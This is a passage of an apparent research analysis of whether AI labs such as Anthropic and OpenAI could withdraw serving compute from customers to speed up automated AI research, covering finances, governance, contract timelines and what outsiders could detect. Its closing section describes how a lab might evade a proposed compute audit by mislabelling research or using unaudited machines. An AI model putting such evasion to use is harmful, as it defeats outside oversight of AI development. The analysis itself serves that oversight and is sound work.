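On these assumptions, Anthropic would need revenue of about $140 billion a year to break even from late 2027 to 2030. That is twice its third-quarter pace, or three times what would be left after the cut. Such growth is plausible for a company whose revenue grew 47 percent between the second and third quarters, and one more quarter at that rate would make up for the whole cut. But Anthropic needs machines to serve new demand, and it would have just given 30 percent of its serving machines to researchers. It would have to grow by charging more, by making its models cheaper to run, or by using new machines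 as they arrived.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen, EconoTimes reports. This gives Anthropic a margin in case demand falls short. If it used that margin to absorb the revenue lost by withdrawing capacity, it would have less left for an ordinary fall in demand.

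### Customers who don't come back

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, according to Rijo. This usually means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much, even after subtracting those who left. A lab that drops a customer spending $1 million this year might therefore also lose several million dollars in sales next year. Spending can't keep multiplying by nine for long, and Anthropic expects its growth rate to fall.

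If Anthropic refused 30 percent of its customers' requests and then lost a tenth of its remaining business, its revenue would fall by 37 percent, or $25 billion a year. If it restored full service a year later and only half of the lost business returned, its revenue would still be about $12.5 billion a year lower than before the cut. Customers who had rebuilt their software around a rival's model would have little reason to switch back quickly.

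The damage would depend on what the research produced. A lab that came back with a much better model might quickly win back most of its customers, but one whose research had produced little would be trying to sell an old model to people it had recently turned away.

### Financing tied to sales or delivery

Some of the money that Anthropic could draw on comes from its suppliers, and a withdrawal might make it harder to get.

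Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion on request until December 2030. Access depends partly on Anthropic meeting targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the funding tied to those targets. Zinner reports that the sum falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Google bought shares then, so as little as $10 billion may be left.

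The revenue targets are blacked out in the published contract, but they are measured over twelve months, so a cut would affect the total slowly. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue had dropped by 30 percent in October 2026 and stayed there, its twelve-month total would still have risen until the middle of 2027, to about $52.6 billion, because the new quarters would have replaced much smaller ones from a year earlier. The total would then have fallen to $47.5 billion by September. Anthropic could therefore make a large cut and still meet a fixed target for months, although the targets probably rise over time.

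Amazon will provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones, rather than sales targets, under their commercial agreements. Moving machines from customers to researchers wouldn't obviously affect this financing, since total capacity would stay the same. Anthropic could have trouble reaching the milestones if it responded to lower revenue by delaying new machines.

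Anthropic also owes Amazon $6.2 billion from older interest-free loans. When they fall due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements. Those payments presumably include Anthropic's revenue from selling Claude through Amazon. If Anthropic had stopped those sales, Amazon would have less to deduct from, and Anthropic might have to repay more in cash.

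Broadcom's rent notes, worth up to $42 billion, are the largest of these arrangements but the least flexible, because Anthropic never receives cash, Rijo reports. They could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion lease, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

If Anthropic missed payments or broke certain other terms, as it might after misjudging a withdrawal, much of the rent could become due immediately. Anthropic might lose the right to pay with notes at the same time. It has also put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

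The money from Google and Amazon has mattered less since the share offering. Even at its maximum of $35 billion, it is small compared with the $264 billion Anthropic can already draw on. Broadcom's terms still matter because they affect how quickly Anthropic has to pay.

### What shareholders can do

Anthropic's outside shareholders have money at stake but little control. A company set up by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares that suppliers bought in November carry no votes. Managers and directors normally decide which machines do research, so shareholders might never get to vote on it.

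Shareholders could sue, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation challenge that balance if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough.

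Winning would be much harder than suing, because the directors would normally only have to show that they had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and hadn't made a decision that no sensible person would approve. Customers can't bring this kind of claim unless they own enough shares, even though the directors are supposed to consider customers' interests.

Directors of ordinary Delaware companies can also give up sales now in the hope of earning more later. Anthropic's board probably wouldn't need its special status to defend a withdrawal it expected to pay off. The status would help more if the board stopped selling a dangerous model and never expected to recover the lost revenue.

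Public-benefit status could give shareholders an argument against a withdrawal. If Anthropic moved machines from serving hospitals and schools to an effort to automate AI research as fast as possible, a shareholder might argue that this wasn't responsible development. A court would probably still leave the decision to the board.

Investors would have a stronger case if Anthropic misled them. The prospectus disclosed the plan to automate AI research, so they can hardly claim to be surprised that Anthropic wants more machines for it. But if the company deliberately turned customers away and told investors that demand had weakened, the investors could sue for fraud.

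Shareholders who object can sell their shares. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares rose as high as $114.99 and fell back to around $95 by the afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A lower share price wouldn't take cash from Anthropic, but it would make raising money by issuing new shares more expensive. It would also reduce the value of employees' shares, which could lead some to leave, and losing many researchers would hurt a lab that wants to speed up its research.

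### Directors, lenders and suppliers

Those who choose the board are best placed to stop a withdrawal. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The founders effectively choose the rest. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust would gain control once enough founders had left.

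The trustees wouldn't lose money if Anthropic's sales fell, so they might accept a withdrawal that ordinary investors would oppose. But the trust looks for people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and some of them might object depending on whether the freed machines went to safety research or to building stronger models.

Lenders have no votes, but they can sometimes refuse to lend or demand their money back. Banks were arranging a credit line for Anthropic that they expected to exceed $10 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That credit line is probably the main part of the $14.8 billion in unused credit. Banks often attach conditions about cash or earnings to such loans, and a company that breaks them may be unable to borrow just when it needs to.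 Even without credit, the funds Anthropic had in September would have covered the lost revenue for six and a half years.

In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of chips for Anthropic to lease. Broadcom promised to support the value of the chips behind the safer part of that debt, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom therefore has more reason than most suppliers to worry about Anthropic's sales. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose its largest expected customer for computing chips and have to compensate the lenders.

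Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have conflicting interests because each has several roles. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from Microsoft's customers, Microsoft would still receive rent for its machines, but it would lose a product it sells and uses. It might gain as a shareholder if the research succeeded, or as a rival AI developer if the research failed.

These companies can't outvote the founders, so their influence comes from what Anthropic will want from them next, such as more machines or, in Google's case, funding that Google can defer. KSL reports that Anthropic acknowledges that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create potential conflicts of interest, which could affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

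### Would investors pay for a withdrawal?

Investors might be willing to fund a lab that sells less if they think its research will be worth more than the lost sales. They have already invested heavily in AI companies that were spending far more than they earned. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres and chips for Anthropic, in a programme announced when the company's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors then bought Anthropic's shares in November, although it had just reported a quarterly operating loss and described its plan to automate AI research.

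The sums also look manageable for shareholders. At $95 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion. It could have replaced a year of lost revenue by selling new shares worth about 1.2 percent of the company. A shareholder who thought the extra research would raise Anthropic's value by even 2 percent should have accepted that trade.

But lenders and shareholders would see a withdrawal differently. A lender earns the same interest however well Anthropic's research turns out, so it has little to gain from a risky bet on that research. Even while Anthropic's sales were growing, most lenders wanted someone else to share the risk. In the $34.5 billion chip deal that Epoch AI describes, Broadcom supported $30 billion of the debt. Most of that debt paid 5.75 percent interest, while investors in the unsupported $4.5 billion, who are also last in line for repayment, got 8.5 percent. Shareholders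 would therefore probably have to fund a withdrawal.

The share offering is also weaker evidence than it seems. Its buyers were paying for a company whose revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and many probably expected the research to lead to more sales. Some would accept Anthropic turning customers away for six months to finish a better model, but far fewer would want to fund a company that had stopped selling and couldn't say when it would start again.

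Shareholders might also ask why Anthropic didn't rent more machines. If serving customers takes 27 percent of its compute spending, as it did in the first half of 2026, then 30 percent of its serving machines cost about $3.2 billion a year. Anthropic would give up $20.3 billion of revenue by moving those machines to research, and its researchers would have only 11 percent more compute. Even at three times the normal price, renting the same amount of compute would cost less than half the lost revenue.

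Investors who believe in the research should therefore prefer to pay for extra machines, as long as someone is selling them.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI would lose less money than Anthropic at first, but it has less money of its own to fall back on. It expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which describes a company presentation reported by the Financial Times. Losing 30 percent of that revenue would cost OpenAI $10.8 billion a year. If OpenAI still divides its compute evenly between research and customers, as it did in 2025, its researchers would get 30 percent more compute. That is a much better trade than Anthropic's, which would give up $20.3 billion for 11 percent more research compute.

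OpenAI already expected to spend $278 billion more than it brought in between 2026 and 2030. That forecast assumes revenue will reach $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew by the same percentage every year and OpenAI lost 30 percent of it from 2027 onwards, the shortfall would rise by about $217 billion, to $495 billion. OpenAI could probably persuade investors to cover one year of lost revenue, but a permanent loss would require them to put in nearly 80 percent more than they had been told to expect.

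Stan points out that OpenAI's partners are financing much of its planned $856 billion of computing power and infrastructure. Even if OpenAI's directors approved the withdrawal, those partners would want to know how it planned to pay them. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and since its restructuring in October 2025 its nonprofit foundation has had the power to appoint and replace the directors. Like Anthropic's trust, the foundation could tolerate a loss of revenue that most investors wouldn't.

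Google could best afford the loss. Losing $20.3 billion a year would take about 12 percent of the cash that Alphabet's operations generated in the year to March 2026. Alphabet needs much of that cash for new data centres, but it has income from search advertising, YouTube and the cloud business to support its AI research.

Alphabet's outside shareholders would struggle to stop Google from withdrawing inference capacity, since the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes. Alphabet isn't a public benefit corporation, so its directors would need to defend the withdrawal as good for the business in the long run. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, already makes much the same argument when Google gives DeepMind machines that cloud customers would have paid to use.

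## How fast could a lab withdraw part of its serving capacity?

Without breaking a promise, a lab could take machines from free users within hours, and from most of its paying customers within about three months. It might have to wait years for the remaining machines, which serve customers with long contracts or run in services that a cloud company controls.

### The first few days

The fastest steps only require the lab to change settings. It can lower rate limits, stop serving free users, or give people a smaller model unless they ask for a larger one. It can also shorten answers, as Anthropic has done by switching some users to "concise" replies when demand was high. A model generates its answer one token at a time, so an answer half as long takes roughly half as much computation to generate, though processing the question takes the same amount.

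Batch jobs are the easiest paid work to postpone. These are large jobs, such as summarising an archive of old insurance claims, that customers submit at a discount because the results can wait up to 24 hours. A lab that normally finishes them in two hours could leave them until the evening and still be on time. But it gains those hours only once, because tomorrow's jobs will arrive whether or not it has finished today's. To keep those machines free for longer, it has to accept fewer batch jobs or charge more for them.

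The lab also has to stop new customers from taking up the capacity it frees. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) reports that GitHub paused new signups for Copilot, its coding assistant, in April 2026. Turning away new customers helps a lab keep the machines it has taken from existing customers, though it doesn't free any more.

Most of these steps are easy to reverse. OpenAI, for example, restored free users' access to its image generator within a week. A lab could therefore try a small withdrawal, see how many customers complained or left, and then decide whether to go further.

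### The next few months

A lab could still give subscribers everything they had paid for if it waited until each plan's next renewal to end the plan or shrink its allowance. Most plans renew within a month.

Retiring a model takes 60 days at Anthropic and normally six months at OpenAI, if they keep to their published notice periods. Commitments to supply reserved throughput last until the contract ends. If customers signed twelve-month contracts evenly through the year, about a twelfth would end each month, and a lab that refused all renewals would halve these commitments in six months. It could reduce them faster by paying some customers to give up their reservations early.

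### Promises that last for years

A three-year contract for OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity, signed in mid-2026, runs until mid-2029. Microsoft can keep selling OpenAI's models until 2032. A lab can try to renegotiate agreements like these, but the other side has little reason to agree unless offered something in return. Even if the lab withdrew from a service run by a cloud company, that company would keep the machines.

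Some of the contracts a lab signs to rent machines last even longer. Forlini reports that Anthropic's run for one to 20 years. These contracts affect how long the lab has to keep paying for the machines, not how fast it can reassign them.

### An invented fleet

No lab publishes how it divides its serving machines among different kinds of customer, so this example uses an invented fleet of a million H100-equivalents, each called a machine here. Epoch AI says that many could handle dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Research uses 600,000 of the machines, and the other 400,000 serve customers.

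| Customers | Machines | What the lab does if it honours every promise |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | 60,000 | Stops serving them on the first day |
| Subscribers | 80,000 | Stops renewing plans; 60,000 machines serve monthly plans and 20,000 serve annual ones |
| Businesses that pay by use | 120,000 | Halves their use at once through rate limits, then drops them after 60 days' notice |
| Businesses with reserved throughput | 40,000 | Waits for their contracts to end, evenly over two years |
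| Customers of cloud-run services | 100,000 | Can't reassign these machines |

The cloud-run services use a tenth of the fleet, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic. The other numbers are guesses, because revenue only roughly indicates how many machines each group needs.

The next table covers two cases in which the lab takes as many machines from customers as it can. In the first, it honours every promise. In the second, it refuses all customers at once and pays whatever credits, refunds or damages it owes.

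| Time since the start | Honouring promises: share of serving withdrawn | Extra research compute | Paying credits instead: share of serving withdrawn | Extra research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 31 percent | 20 percent | 75 percent | 50 percent |
| 30 days | 46 percent | 31 percent | 75 percent | 50 percent |
| 90 days | 62 percent | 42 percent | 75 percent | 50 percent |
| One year | 70 percent | 47 percent | 75 percent | 50 percent |

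The 30-day figure, for instance, adds up the machines the lab could have taken by then. It could take 60,000 from free users, 60,000 from monthly subscribers, and 60,000 from businesses that pay by use, by lowering their rate limits. Annual subscriptions and reserved throughput add about 1,600 each as contracts run out. The total is roughly 183,000 of the 400,000 serving machines. Adding them to the 600,000 already doing research would increase research capacity by 31 percent.

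Breaking its promises would give the lab 178,000 more machines on the first day but only 20,000 more by the end of the year. The difference averages about 52,000 machines over the year. Renting that many for a year would cost roughly $550 million to $690 million at the $1.20 to $1.50 per machine-hour that Epoch AI uses for long cloud contracts in 2025. Renting at short notice would cost more, but it would probably still be cheaper than breaking the contracts, if the lab could find the machines.

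The results depend heavily on the notice period for businesses that pay by use. With six months' notice instead of 60 days, the lab could have withdrawn only 47 percent of its serving capacity after 90 days. If it ignored its retirement policy and relied on a contract that, like Anthropic's, lets it end the agreement with 30 days' notice, it could have withdrawn more than 60 percent after a month.

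A lab that wanted to keep its business customers would withdraw much less capacity. By dropping only free users and subscribers, it could move about 122,000 machines from serving to research in 30 days and a total of 140,000 in a year. Its research compute would grow by 20 percent in the first month and 23 percent over the year.

### Getting the machines ready

The table counts machines from the moment they stop serving customers, but researchers would get them a little later because the lab first has to let them finish their current requests. A chat answer usually takes seconds or minutes, while an agent might be hours into a long task. The lab can wait for the agent, move its work to another machine, or stop it and annoy the customer.

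The next step is to load the software for the new job. This is quick if the machine will keep running the same model, but as a research agent. A training run needs different software and large amounts of data, so it takes longer to set up.

Location can cause the longest delay. Research agents and small experiments can run almost anywhere, but a large training run works best on thousands of chips with fast connections between them. A lab's capacity can be spread across several states, as with Project Rainier, which has sites in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*). If a lab freed a third of the machines at each of three sites, it might have to move the remaining customers to two of the sites before it could use the other for training.

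These delays probably add hours for research agents and days or weeks for a big training run. Buying new capacity is slower. Even in Anthropic's unusually quick deal with SpaceX, the capacity took weeks to arrive.

### Machines that customers don't need at night

Labs need enough machines for their busiest hours, so some machines would sit idle at night without other work. Albergotti reported in October 2025 that Anthropic used most of its million Trainium2 chips at Rainier for inference. It switched some of them to training runs in the evening and paused those runs during the day when customers came back.

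Similarly, the Chinese lab DeepSeek says it serves customers on all its nodes, each a group of eight chips, during the day and gives some of them to research and training at night. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's description. Over one 24-hour period in February 2025, the service used 278 nodes at its busiest and about 227 on average, so on average about 18 percent of the peak capacity was free for other work.

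If the invented lab had DeepSeek's daily demand pattern on the 300,000 serving machines it controls, it could give researchers the equivalent of 55,000 full-time machines without refusing any requests. That would increase research compute by 9 percent. DeepSeek's pattern may be unusual, though. Demand falls less at night if a lab has customers on every continent or customers who leave agents running while they sleep.

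If the invented lab already used its quiet hours this way, it would start a withdrawal with the equivalent of 655,000 research machines instead of 600,000. Taking all 300,000 serving machines would then increase its research compute by 37 percent rather than 50 percent.

Some machines can't do either job. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute, and gives an example in which 7 percent is idle. This covers spare machines that replace broken ones, downtime, and new racks that the lab hasn't started using. A lab could perhaps trim that share, but it needs the spares. OpenAI seems to have had little slack in early 2025, when Altman said it didn't have hundreds of thousands of GPUs "spinning idly" (Windows Central, *OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things*).

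### Do research budgets really compete with customers?

Real labs may not move machines between research and serving as freely as the invented lab does. In a comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk, a reader objected that each research team at a top lab gets its compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep almost all of its machines busy. If so, researchers don't gain machines when customer demand is low or lose them when it is high.

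The commenter gives no evidence beyond calling this well known, but it makes sense for large projects. A team partway through a two-month training run needs to know which machines it will have next week. Anthropic's evening training runs are an exception, but the company can plan for them because customer use drops at about the same time every day.

OpenAI also moved machines at short notice in March 2025, when its image generator became too popular. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in remarks quoted by Gizmodo that the company took "a bunch of compute from research" and used it for customers. He called the decisions "very painful" and said they sacrificed the future for the present. This was the reverse of a withdrawal, but the technical work is similar. OpenAI's leaders could presumably overrule a serving budget as quickly as they overruled a research budget.

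Fixed budgets probably affect when a withdrawal happens more than whether it happens. A lab would be most likely to move machines when it sets the next quarter's budgets. Researchers with experiments waiting could then use the extra machines almost immediately.

The same commenter argued that adding AI researchers won't speed up research much, because labs are short of compute and good ideas. If compute is what they lack, that is a reason to take machines from customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this argument with a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

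labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles the labour but research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46 percent. If the lab also doubles its research compute, the pace doubles. A lab whose AI systems are getting better at research therefore has a growing reason to give them more compute for experiments.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research was due to AI. Tadepalli uses the model to account for the extra research compute and puts AI's share below half.

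The same formula also suggests that a withdrawal would speed up research by a smaller percentage than it increased compute. A lab that increased its research compute by 33 percent with the same labour would make progress about 14 percent faster. The gain would be larger if the lab used some of the machines to run more AI researchers. The exponents are rough assumptions, not measurements of any particular lab.

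### Giving all the new machines to research

A lab can avoid most of these problems by leaving its customers' machines alone and giving researchers every new machine that arrives. Let s be the share of compute that serves customers at the start, and let g be the factor by which the whole fleet has grown. If serving capacity stays fixed, research compute grows by a factor of

(g − s) / (1 − s)

A fleet growing 2.5-fold a year reaches 1.257 times its original size after three months, so g is 1.257. The hypothetical fleet, which started with 40 percent of its compute serving customers, would then have 1,257,000 machines, with 400,000 still serving customers and 857,000 doing research. Research compute would have grown by 43 percent, compared with 33 percent from withdrawing half of all serving capacity at once.

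But 26 percentage points of that 43 percent increase in research compute would have happened anyway if the lab had kept dividing new machines 60:40 between research and customers. A lab that took 200,000 machines from customers on the first day, and then divided new ones 60:40, would have 954,000 research machines after three months. That is nearly 100,000 more than the lab that got the 43 percent increase without taking any machines from customers.

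At this growth rate, the second lab would catch up after a little over five months. Each fleet would then have 1.5 million machines, with 1.1 million doing research and 400,000 serving customers. The second lab catches up when the fleet has grown by half, whatever share of it served customers at the start. The lead a lab gains by withdrawing half of its serving capacity is therefore temporary, and it shrinks every time new machines arrive.

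#### Is 2.5-fold growth realistic?

The figure of 2.5 comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The formula requires the growth rate of one lab's whole fleet, but this estimate covers only new chips and combines all buyers. Epoch AI's estimates for individual labs show much faster growth in 2025.

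| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold |

These estimates have wide ranges, especially for DeepMind, whose 2024 figure could be anywhere from 214,000 to 775,000. Spending is easier to track, and by You's figures it grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Computing power can grow faster than spending if newer chips do more work per dollar, or more slowly if a lab has to buy expensive short-term capacity. A figure of 2.5 is probably too low for either company.

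Faster growth makes it more attractive to leave customers' machines alone. The next table again starts with 40 percent of compute serving customers.

| Fleet growth per year | Extra research compute after three months, all new machines to research | Extra research compute after three months, new machines divided as before | Time to catch up with a lab that withdrew half its serving capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
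| 2.5-fold | 43 percent | 26 percent | 5.3 months |
| 3-fold | 53 percent | 32 percent | 4.4 months |
| 4-fold | 69 percent | 41 percent | 3.5 months |

The leading labs' growth could also slow. Epoch AI points out that they have been growing faster than the world's supply of chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only about as fast as chipmakers can supply them. Slower growth would strengthen the case for a withdrawal.

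The supply of new machines also depends on decisions made long before they arrive. LongYield estimated in May 2026 that the $65 billion pledged to Anthropic wouldn't become working capacity for 18 to 24 months. A lab that suddenly wants more research compute can redirect only the new machines already on their way. Some of those might be reserved for customers, and others might be meant for a cloud-run service.

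#### What customers would notice

If each machine did more work, customers might hardly notice that their share of the machines was shrinking. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips are better at inference than their raw power suggests, so each unit of computing power could, on average, handle nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

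A lab could use this by moving customers onto its newest chips and giving researchers the older ones. It could serve more people with the same raw computing power, or the same number with less. But the researchers might object, since many of them also run agents and would want the new chips for the same reason as customers do.

Growth in compute also gives a lab a reason to wait. Gan calculates that if compute quadruples in a year, a research programme that would use half of a lab's compute today would need only one eighth if the lab started a year later and worked at the same speed. That would leave far more machines for customers. A lab that thinks it is in a close race may not be willing to wait.

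### What outsiders could see

Customers would see the first signs, but they would struggle to tell a withdrawal from an ordinary shortage.

| Stage | Possible signs | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| First few days | Lower limits, more refused requests, slower or shorter answers, a smaller default model | A surge in demand, or a technical fault |
| Next few months | Smaller subscription allowances, retirement notices without a similar replacement, an end to sales of reserved throughput | New prices or new products |
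| Over years | Models disappearing from a cloud company's service, long contracts that the lab doesn't renew | A dispute between the companies, or weak demand |
| All new machines to research | Long waits for new customers, limits that stay the same while new data centres open | Demand growing even faster than supply |

High demand is a believable excuse because it is often the real reason. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, although the largest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. A public request for more machines also reveals little about how a lab plans to use them. In April 2025, Altman asked on X whether anyone had GPU capacity in "100k chunks", according to NDTV. He wanted it for customers, but a lab that wanted more for research could post the same request.

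The best clue that a lab was withdrawing capacity would be a fall in the total number of tokens it processes for customers. Usage limits also tighten when demand surges, but the lab then processes more tokens than ever. Labs sometimes publish these totals, but they can stop at any time. Companies that resell several labs' models could also notice if one lab was refusing many more requests than the others.

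Financial reports would give better evidence, but they would come out later. If a listed lab withdrew capacity on 1 January, the change would first appear in its January to March results, which companies usually publish in late April or May. Cost of revenue would fall or grow more slowly, and research and development costs would rise.

Compute spending as a share of revenue is a less useful sign of a withdrawal, because it also rises when a lab buys expensive short-term capacity, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

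Outsiders could miss a withdrawal if they relied on the measurements that labs already publish. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July and that research led by AI used 12 percent. If the company doubled its research compute by reassigning machines that had served customers, and divided the new total in the same proportions, both percentages would stay the same. To detect the withdrawal, outsiders would need to know how much compute served customers.

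Dean and Larsen propose that each lab log what every machine is doing and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, serving customers takes 21 percent of the compute, including 2 percent whose results the lab also uses for training. A large withdrawal of serving capacity would show up in the next report.

An audit might not detect a small withdrawal. Dean and Larsen think a lab could evade a simple version of the scheme, for instance by labelling research as something else or by using machines outside the audit. They estimate that stronger checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the hypothetical lab could move 60,000 machines, as many as it uses for all its free users, without the auditor being sure.

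Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations. Under its September 2026 proposal, they would have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could notice and report a change in the machines' work within days if the company lets them see data on that work and they are free to disclose what they find.

Outsiders would find it hardest to notice a lab that gave its new machines to research. The lab wouldn't need to cancel a service or notify customers, and satellite pictures can show a new data centre but not what its chips are doing. The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to customers seems to have fallen sharply in the year to mid-2026, but the public could work this out only after the company published its prospectus in October.
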